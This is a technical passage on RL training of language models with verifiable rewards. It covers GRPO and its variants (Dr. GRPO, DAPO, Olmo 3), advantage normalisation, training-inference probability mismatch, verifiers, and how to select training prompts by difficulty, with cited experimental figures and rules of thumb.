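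$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, sampling in groups of eight produces about one mixed group per thousand rollouts. Larger groups do not make successes more common, but they make a failed rollout more likely to share its group with a success.

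Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with pass rates measured from 64 rollouts of Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight would give no signal, as would 17 per cent of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded rollouts gave 43 per cent, so the formula fits well. These figures describe one fixed model, and the share of groups without a signal changes as training makes some prompts easy.

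Small groups also weaken the signal from hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11 rollouts for its average update to reach 95 per cent of the size it would have with a very large group. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69 rollouts, and with eight its average update reaches only 54 per cent of that size.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, measured how often groups were mixed during training. They trained models on either the tenth of a dataset that the starting model failed most often or the tenth it failed least often. For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, 34 per cent of training steps had mixed rewards with the hardest prompts, but only 4 per cent did with the easiest, which the model soon solved every time. Across their runs, the share of mixed steps explained about two thirds of the variation in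 improvement. One exception was Phi-4, which gained 30 points on an object-tracking task from easy prompts even though only 14 per cent of its steps had mixed rewards.

### The difficulty bias

When a group contains both successes and failures, the size of each advantage depends on how many there are of each and on whether the trainer divides by the standard deviation. The table gives the advantage of each success, then that of each failure.

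| Successes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Mean subtracted only | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than prompts of medium difficulty, because their standard deviations are small. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a question-level difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

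Verma describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the single unusual rollout in a group, but not of the prompt as a whole. Write s_i for the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, and k for the number of successes. Setting aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, Bay and Yearick prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the update from one prompt is

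$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradients for the correct and wrong rollouts, and σ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. If the two averages differ by the same amount for both prompts, a group with one success therefore has 66 per cent of the influence of an even split under GRPO, and 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO. An even split has the most influence under both.

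The division also changes what training maximises. With large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the average pass rate, while GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on a prompt. Under GRPO, a small gain at a pass rate of 0.05 counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 0.5.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the run. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division raised scores by 0.06 on average when training Llama 3.1 8B to express uncertainty accurately. But when Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, the hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning could not carry over between prompts as it does in a language model. The division also at least doubles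 every update at a given learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who wants to concentrate on hard prompts has some reason to keep the division.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation gives nearly the same method as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two methods' advantages differ only by the constant factor G/(G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts in the group. With one success in eight rollouts, RLOO gives the success an advantage of +1 and each failure −0.14, instead of +0.875 and −0.125.

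Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not correct the errors from estimating a pass rate with a small group. At a true pass rate of 0.01, a correct answer should score 9.9 standard deviations above the mean reward, but in a group of eight it can score at most 2.65 above the group's mean. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, among groups with both correct and incorrect answers, GRPO on average underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts, with or without the division.

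### What Olmo 3 and DAPO change

Olmo 3 combines Dr. GRPO's advantage with several changes from DAPO and a correction for differences between software. For one group, Ettinger and colleagues maximise

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\,c\Big)\,\min\big(u_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(u_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)$$

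with A_i equal to R_i minus the group's mean reward. Here π_gen is the probability reported by the software that generated the rollout, π_old is the probability that the training software computes for the same token with the same weights, and c is a cap on their ratio.

DAPO gives the clearest evidence on several of these changes because it adds them one at a time. It trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and tests it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

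| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Higher upper clip | 38 |
| Gradual penalty near the length limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | 42 |
| Replace groups with equal rewards | 50 |

Each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added, so the eight points in the last row do not show how much replacing groups would improve plain GRPO. The benefit of the two changes for overlong answers is also less certain than the table suggests. Ettinger and colleagues tried ignoring cut-off rollouts and found no consistent improvement. DAPO's gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so it lowers the reward for an 18,432-token answer by 0.5.

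### Replacing groups that give no signal

A group with equal rewards takes up space in the batch without adding to the gradient. As DAPO's run progressed, the model got more prompts right in every rollout, so fewer prompts contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. The team therefore generated extra groups and discarded those with equal rewards until the batch was full.

Ettinger and colleagues say that DAPO generated three times as many prompts as each batch needed. Their version, active sampling, keeps requesting rollouts until enough of them have a non-zero advantage. They found that this made training considerably more stable and stopped the effective batch from shrinking.

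Refilling also changes which prompts the policy learns from. With groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 almost always gets into the batch, while one at 0.01 gets in about one time in 13. The hardest prompts are therefore much rarer in the training batches than in the dataset.

### Counting tokens equally

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts. If two wrong answers have the same advantage but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, each token of the longer answer gets a quarter of the penalty. Among correct answers, shorter ones are reinforced more per token. Training can therefore make wrong answers longer without improving them.

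When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, stopped that growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. They found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. An increase in answer length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason more carefully.

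DAPO and Olmo 3 use a token-level loss, which divides by the total number of tokens in all the rollouts. The formula above does this for one group, and Olmo 3 does it across the batch. Each token counts equally, so a long rollout has more influence than a short one. In DAPO's tests this added only one point, but the team kept it because training was more stable and answer length grew more steadily.

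### A higher upper clip

With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can gain from training only until it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Equal clipping in both directions therefore restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. DAPO's early runs showed entropy collapse, in which a model's rollouts for the same prompt become nearly identical. This is particularly harmful in GRPO because identical rollouts get identical rewards.

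To fix this, DAPO raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one round, instead of 0.012. The difference compounds because the limit applies afresh to each new batch of rollouts. After ten rounds at the limit, the probability would be about 12 times its starting value instead of about 6. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because raising it could push some tokens' probabilities to zero, which would leave the model with fewer ways to continue.

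### Leaving out the KL term

In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes this reason for the penalty, since its accuracy does not depend on how close the policy is to the reference model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. DAPO also argues for dropping it because a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point.

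In *Q&A 3*, Lambert broadly agrees with the argument about verifiers but notes that practice varies. DeepSeek-R1's objective includes a KL term, while the Kimi K3 report does not mention one.

Ettinger and colleagues saw no over-optimisation or instability after removing the penalty. But about a fifth of the prompts for Olmo 3's Think model are chat prompts, where a judge model grades the answers, so the argument about rule-based checks does not apply to them. Mixing the data may have partly made up for the missing penalty. When the team trained only on instruction constraints, chat scores fell as constraint scores rose, and training on the full mixture avoided this. Even a rule-based verifier can accept a bad answer, so removing the penalty is safest when the check closely matches the task.

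### When two programs disagree about probabilities

Most training systems use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order their additions differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. The update then treats rollouts from one policy as samples from a slightly different one.

The mismatch between generation and training software is usually small, but it can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary generation software with a version built to match the training program exactly, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a simple policy-gradient method without clipping. The training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the ordinary software, but reached 0.753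 with the matching version. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models like this one, which send each token through a few selected sub-networks, because a rounding difference can change which sub-networks they select.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated importance sampling, the first factor inside Olmo 3's sum. It multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the training program's probability for that token to the generating program's, capped at c. For example, if the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, the weight is 1.2. If they are 0.50 and 0.01, the ratio is 50, and a cap of 2 keeps that token from dominating the update. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the correction stabilises training even when the generating program uses heavily rounded numbers.

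Capping the ratio deliberately leaves some error uncorrected. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated that, on a mixture-of-experts model, a few extreme tokens made their error bound with the exact ratio more than twenty times as large as the corresponding bound without correction. They also found that a fixed cap mainly affects unlikely tokens, because the same numerical discrepancy changes the ratio more for those tokens than for nearly certain ones. Their replacement cap is 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training program's probability for the token and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.1 for a token with probability 0.9. The replacement cap gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

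Capping the ratios of individual tokens may not be enough. In the experiments with matching software, the best correction capped the ratios and rejected whole rollouts whose total mismatch was too large. Its results came close to those of a run with no mismatch. GRPO runs also deteriorated, even with the usual clipping.

### Verifiers for different tasks

Ettinger and colleagues use a different check for each kind of task.

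| Task | Check | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program tidies the final answer and compares it with a reference answer | 1 or 0 |
| Code | The submitted program runs against a set of tests | 1 if all pass, otherwise 0; or the share that pass |
| Instruction constraints | A separate function tests each constraint | 1 if the answer meets all of them, otherwise 0 |
| Chat with a reference answer | A judge model compares the answer with the reference | A score from 0 to 1 |
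| Open-ended chat | A judge model rates the answer by itself | A score from 0 to 1 |

For mathematics, the comparison has to treat different forms of the same answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as equal. Olmo 3 uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, for this. DAPO avoids much of the difficulty by rewriting its questions so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new question is a + b + c.

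If eight programs written for a hard prompt each pass between two and seven of ten tests, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all of them, so the group gives no signal. Rewarding the share of tests passed separates better attempts from worse ones, but it also rewards programs that handle only the easy cases. Ettinger and colleagues experimented with both rewards. For most of their code data, they used a model to generate the problems' solutions and tests, ran each solution against its tests, and kept only problems whose solution passed more than 80 per cent of them. They then removed the failed tests.

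Instruction prompts contain up to five constraints, and prompts with more constraints are much harder. If a model meets each constraint 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five only 33 per cent of the time.

The judge for chat is Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode turned off. Its scores can fall between 0 and 1, so a group can have unequal rewards even when the answers are about equally good. Suppose the judge gives four answers 0.70 and four 0.72. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.01 and +0.01, which barely affect the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn them into −1 and +1, the same as for a mathematics prompt with four correct answers and four wrong ones. Olmo 3 leaves out this division, which has the further benefit of keeping small and possibly meaningless differences in judge scores from counting as much as the difference between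 right and wrong.

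## Choosing prompts of the right difficulty

Since GRPO learns only from groups of answers with mixed results, developers look for prompts that the current policy solves some of the time. They have to sample answers to find these prompts, and sampling takes more compute than any other part of training.

### Measuring pass rates

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take the checkpoint that reinforcement learning will start from. Sample several rollouts per prompt, with the same temperature, prompt format, length limit and verifier that training will use.
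2. Compute each prompt's pass rate.
3. Remove prompts the model almost always solves. Set aside those it never solved, since some of them will have wrong reference answers. A gentler option is to keep every prompt but draw the less useful ones less often.
4. Measure again as the model improves.

For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt and dropped every prompt with six or more successes (a pass rate above 62.5 per cent).

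The length limit belongs in step 1 because an answer cut off at the limit counts as a failure. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, cut the share of hard problems from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent. The paper also reports that switching from GPT-5-nano to gpt-oss-120b, with the same problems and limit, moved 32.3 per cent of 15,470 problems between "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Some of that movement must be sampling noise, because gpt-oss-120b had only eight attempts at each problem.

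### How precise an estimate is

A few rollouts say little about a single prompt. The table gives exact 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true pass rate.

| Successes | Estimated pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 to 0.37 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 8 of 32 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.43 |
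| 16 of 32 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.68 |

Olmo 3's rule will drop about 14 per cent of prompts whose true pass rate is 0.5 and keep about 32 per cent of those at 0.75. Neither error does much harm. The dropped prompts are a small share of the useful ones, and a group of eight answers to a prompt at 0.75 still contains both correct and incorrect answers 90 per cent of the time.

Identifying very hard prompts is less reliable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,023 mathematics problems and called a problem hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. They calculated how closely two independent evaluations of the same checkpoint would agree on which problems were hard, dividing the number of problems both evaluations labelled hard by the number that at least one did. Agreement is 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73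 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, and reaching 0.90 is projected to take 242. They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before measuring, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges.

The figure for eight rollouts is low because only a prompt with no successes gets an estimate at or below the 0.1 threshold. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2 fails all eight attempts 17 per cent of the time and wrongly gets the label, while one with a rate of 0.05 succeeds at least once 34 per cent of the time and wrongly goes without it.

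Repeated evaluations help most if the developer pools the successes. Chakma and colleagues found agreement of 0.88 when they pooled 128 rollouts into one estimate, but 0.79 when they split the same rollouts into four blocks and classed a problem as hard only if it came out hard in all four.

Noisy labels may still be good enough for training. The team trained models under two labelling rules, which removed 5.0 and 27.6 per cent of the usable training signal. Accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one point, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

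### How quickly the estimates go out of date

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset through a GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem at each of 14 checkpoints. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Of the 270 problems that started with a pass rate between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were still in that range at the end. Sampling noise explains little of this change, since a problem whose true pass rate stayed at 0.5 would be measured within the range nearly 90 per cent of the time.

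The ranking of the problems by difficulty changed much less. The rank correlation between the first and last pass rates was 0.81, so an old measurement can still be used to rank problems roughly by difficulty, but not to identify the ones the policy now solves half the time.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus and colleagues asked which prompts a developer should choose if the budget covers only a tenth of them. They sampled five rollouts for each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and ranked the problems by pass rate. They trained separate copies of each model on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth near the median and a random tenth. Each run made 1,000 updates, with eight rollouts of one prompt per update, so each of the roughly 747 prompts came up once or twice.

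| Gain on the GSM8K test, in points | Easiest | Median | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The hardest tenth of prompts produced the largest gains every time, but the difference was large only between the easiest tenth and the rest. The hardest tenth gained 1.0 to 4.7 points more than a random tenth, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across random seeds. The evidence for avoiding easy prompts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing the hardest ones.

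If training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39.4 points, the model was at most 60.6 per cent accurate before training, which is poor for a model of its size on school mathematics. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers and present them in the form the checker expected.

A second comparison split 1,000 GSM8K problems by whether the starting model's pass rate was below 0.25. Qwen3-4B reached 84 per cent after training on the 409 problems below 0.25, 70 per cent on the other 591, and 77 per cent on all 1,000. Adding the easier problems made the result worse, perhaps because each run had a fixed number of updates and some were spent on easy problems.

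The other tests are small. A task about tracking shuffled objects had 125 training problems, so a tenth is 12. Training on the hardest 12 raised Qwen3-4B's score by 13.6 points and training on a random 12 lowered it by 1.6, but with so few prompts the result may depend on which ones were in each set. Pikus and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B models on 15 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, allowing eight attempts at each. After training on the hardest tenth, the share solved rose from 33.3 to 40.0 per cent, or from five problems to six. One extra problem is no evidence that the skill carried over to harder mathematics.

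### Filtering to the middle during training

Online filtering measures difficulty with rollouts from the current policy. It works like DAPO's batch refilling, but the trainer can also discard groups with both correct and incorrect answers if their pass rate is outside a chosen band. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They first ran SFT on about 1,100 worked solutions, then GRPO with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at each step.

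| Current pass rate of the prompts kept | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 28.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Below 0.6, with no lower limit | 25.8 |
| Above 0.4, with no upper limit | 23.8 |

The paper prints 27.3 for the second row, but the five scores beside it average 28.1.

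Filters with both an upper and a lower limit did better than plain GRPO, and filters with only one limit did slightly worse. The differences between neighbouring rows are probably noise. Removing only the prompts that failed every time lowered the average from 26.3 to 24.9, even though those groups give no signal about correctness. One of the five benchmarks has 30 problems, and two more correct answers on it account for 1.3 of the 3.5 points gained by the 0.2 to 0.8 filter. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved from 39.6 to 41.8 with a 0.3 to 0.7 filter.

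A narrow pass-rate band wastes rollouts on prompts that are then rejected. With 16 rollouts, the 0.4 to 0.6 filter accepts only 7, 8 or 9 successes, so it rejects a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5 about 45 per cent of the time. In the experiment, training with this filter beat plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half the updates plain GRPO needed to reach it, but training took longer overall because each batch took longer to fill.

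Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the middle. They measure how much there is to learn from a prompt by the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. For a prompt with pass rate p and a reward of 0 or 1, this is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{init}}\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

One proof shows that the KL divergence between the initial policy and the optimal policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the prompt's pass rate and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This bound is largest at p = 0.5, but the proof assumes that β is much larger than 1, and typical values are far smaller. With β at 0.1, the exact formula gives a divergence of 4.3 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 6.7 at 0.1, so by this measure the model can learn more from the harder prompt. The case for prompts of medium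 difficulty therefore rests on the experiments and on how often prompts produce groups containing both correct and incorrect answers.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams measured difficulty at different times. Pikus and colleagues measured it once and kept the same prompts for 1,000 updates. If the policy solves a prompt on half of its attempts at the start, it may soon solve it on every attempt. Qwen3-4B received mixed rewards in 25 per cent of updates when trained on the tenth of prompts around median difficulty, compared with 34 per cent when trained on the hardest tenth. Bae and colleagues measured difficulty again at every step and replaced prompts that had become easy.

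As a result, their filter selected harder prompts as training went on. When they afterwards tested the starting model on the selected batches, the later batches were harder for it than the earlier ones. So in both experiments, the policy spent much of its training on prompts that would have been hard for it at the start.

Bae and colleagues' results with offline filters are consistent with this. Selecting prompts once, by whether the starting model's pass rate was between 0.2 and 0.8, gave an average score of 26.3, no better than plain GRPO. Using the pass rate of a stronger 7-billion-parameter model instead gave 28.4. Prompts of medium difficulty for the stronger model are harder for the one in training, so they probably stayed useful for longer.

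Papers also use "hard" for different pass rates. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found hard prompts the least useful, but it defined them as prompts the starting model failed on all eight attempts. Adding prompts the model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts almost always helped. Results from training on the never-solved prompts varied widely between models and benchmarks.

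This only partly resolves the disagreement. For Qwen3-4B, 41 per cent of the 1,000 problems in the second comparison by Pikus and colleagues had a pass rate below 0.25, so the hardest tenth of GSM8K must have included many problems with no success in five attempts. Most of those would also fail an eight-rollout test. They may have become solvable because the models improved so quickly on school mathematics, whereas the other study drew its problems from a harder set and used smaller models. Nobody has run both selection rules on the same model and data with enough seeds to settle the question.

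Training on harder prompts also takes longer to improve a model. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 coding questions of one difficulty level at a time. Easy questions gave the fastest early gains, medium questions eventually did as well or better, and hard questions improved the model much more slowly. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training on hard examples alone was much slower than training on the full dataset, but it gave a higher pass@128 on problems the starting model could not solve. A developer who stops early or measures only first-attempt accuracy could miss that benefit.

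### Curricula of rising difficulty

A curriculum presents easier prompts first and harder ones later. Li, Chen and Lu tested one that trains only on prompts whose current pass rate falls in a given band, and moves to a harder band when accuracy on a separate set of problems stops improving. They compared it with simpler methods on GSM8K, using three random seeds.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
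| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Current pass rate fixed at 0.375 to 0.625 | 64.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order, from the starting model's pass rates | 65.2% |
| Rising difficulty, in the 0.25 to 0.5 band | 65.9% |
| The same run after 100 more updates, at 0.125 to 0.375 | 64.1% |

Keeping prompts in the middle band of difficulty did no better than plain GRPO here, unlike in the experiments by Bae and colleagues. Moving to slightly harder prompts helped in all three runs, but moving to still harder ones hurt in all three. The differences are small, though. The 1.4-point lead over the fixed middle band is about 19 of the 1,319 questions. The last row also compares a selected checkpoint with one at a fixed point 100 updates later, so part of the fall may come from how the first checkpoint was selected.

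Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They generated arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, for example by the number of reasoning steps, and trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tried easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders with both SFT and reinforcement learning, using the same number of updates for each order. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B trained on problems of one to five steps and then attempted problems of eleven or more. It solved 3 per cent of the longer problems before training, 27 per cent after training in random order and 28 per cent after an easy-to-hard curriculum.

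These puzzles had fixed difficulty levels, and the models could already solve some puzzles at most of those levels, so random order still produced mixed groups. A curriculum may matter more if most of the dataset is out of reach at first. Still, the result suggests that choosing which prompts to include matters more than ordering them.

### Predicting difficulty to save rollouts

Measuring pass rates for a large pool of prompts in advance can take more rollouts than training on it. Eight rollouts for each of 40,000 prompts add up to 320,000, whereas the 256-step runs by Bae and colleagues used about 65,000 in their updates. Filtering during training avoids the advance measurement but discards many groups of rollouts. Several methods therefore try to predict pass rates before sampling.

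*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GPS, a method that trains a small model alongside the policy. The small model learns from the results on all earlier prompts, so it can estimate the pass rate of a prompt the policy has never tried. GPS picks prompts with predicted pass rates near 0.5 and favours variety within and between batches. The table compares GPS with random selection, a method that tracks each prompt's own history, and dynamic sampling, in which DAPO replaces groups whose rewards are all equal.

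| Selection | 1.5B model: average score | Hours | 7B model: average score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| Each prompt's own history | 55.4 | 17 | 65.9 | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

GPS matched dynamic sampling with up to 69 per cent fewer rollouts. Tracking each prompt separately worked less well, probably because most of the 40,300 prompts came up too rarely to build a history. Part of GPS's gain comes from varying the prompts, since scores on a number puzzle fell substantially when the team removed this feature.

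At the start of a run, there are no past results from which to estimate how hard each prompt is for the policy. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) bases its initial estimates on a smaller model, which answers every prompt 16 times. The smaller model's pass rate on a prompt counts as about four observations of the policy. If the smaller model succeeds in 8 of 16 attempts, the prompt starts with two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures. If the policy then succeeds in 7 of 8 attempts, the totals become nine successes and three failures, and the estimated pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

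The method ranks prompts by the expected chance of a mixed group, allowing for uncertainty about the pass rate. With groups of eight, that chance is 0.99 for a prompt with a known pass rate of 0.5, but only 0.78 when nothing is known about the pass rate, because the policy may always solve the prompt or always fail. In the example above, the chance falls from 0.89 to 0.83 after the policy's seven successes, so the prompt moves down the ranking.

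Over 16 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, ThinkPrior reduced the share of groups without a signal in the first ten steps by 55 per cent, compared with the same method without the small model's answers. Final accuracy was about the same. Combined with dynamic sampling, ThinkPrior cut the larger model's rollouts from 8,256 to 7,381, a saving of 875, but the small model first had to write 4,000 answers. If the compute per answer is proportional to model size, the savings make up for this preparation after about two runs on the same prompts.

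*Train at Moving Edge* (2026) combines past results with a quick check of each prompt just before its rollouts, to catch outdated predictions. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) keeps every prompt in the batch but varies the number of rollouts per prompt. It predicts each prompt's pass rate from recent results, then divides a fixed rollout budget to minimise noise in the gradient.

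### Rules of thumb

1. **Remove easy prompts first.** The easiest tenth gave the smallest gain for all four models that Pikus and colleagues trained on GSM8K, and eight rollouts are enough to find most of these prompts.
2. **Use about 40 rollouts to label individual prompts as very hard.** With eight, the lists that Chakma and colleagues studied would agree only 63 per cent of the time.
3. **If you select prompts only once, lean towards hard ones with at least one success.** They stay useful for longer than prompts that start near 0.5.
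4. **If you filter during training, start with pass rates of 0.2 to 0.8.** Bae and colleagues gained at most 0.3 points from narrower bands, which cost more rollouts.
5. **Measure again during a long run.** Only 21 per cent of the medium prompts that Li, Chen and Lu followed were still medium at the end.
6. **Try random order before building a curriculum.** Mordig and colleagues found no consistent gain from any order they tested.
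7. **Consider a difficulty predictor when discarded rollouts take up much of the budget.** Qu and colleagues cut training time by 28 to 47 per cent compared with dynamic sampling, but a short run may not repay the preparation.
8. **Include a run on randomly chosen prompts.** On GSM8K, random selection came within five points of the hardest tenth for every model.

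## Training on prompts the model never solves

When every rollout on a prompt fails, GRPO gets no signal from that prompt. Sampling more can help, but it takes a lot of compute when the pass rate is very low. At a pass rate of 0.001, it takes about 690 rollouts to have an even chance of at least one correct answer. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, DAPO's training set, and the model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

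The share of prompts that a model never solves during training depends heavily on the model. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on the same set of prompts. Over a whole run, Llama 3.2 3B never produced a correct rollout for 40.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 10.3 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.3 per cent for Qwen3 4B.

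For their main experiments, Qu and colleagues used 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed on all 128 attempts. They allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt so that the length limit would not make easy problems look hard. But 128 failures do not prove that the pass rate is zero. In the results, the untrained model solves these problems on 0.57 per cent of its attempts, and a model with exactly that pass rate on a problem would fail 128 times in a row about half the time. Some of the 256 were therefore hard prompts, with rare successes that ordinary GRPO could find.

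### Why more exploration did not help

Exploration means trying answers that the policy would rarely give. A standard way to encourage it is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. When Qu and colleagues added an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, the model solved about the same share of problems at least once in eight attempts as it did with plain GRPO, but its output became increasingly random and never recovered.

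Raising the upper clip limit, which DAPO does to keep rollouts varied, also increased randomness without helping the model solve more problems. A correct answer to one of these problems contains tokens to which the model assigned low probability. A higher limit lets an update raise the probability of those tokens a lot, but one or two gradient steps cannot make the whole answer likely. The update therefore takes probability from previously likely tokens without moving all of it to the correct answer. Words such as "wait" and "maybe", which can have many different continuations, often gain the most. This makes the next rollouts more random, and the effect builds up over repeated updates.

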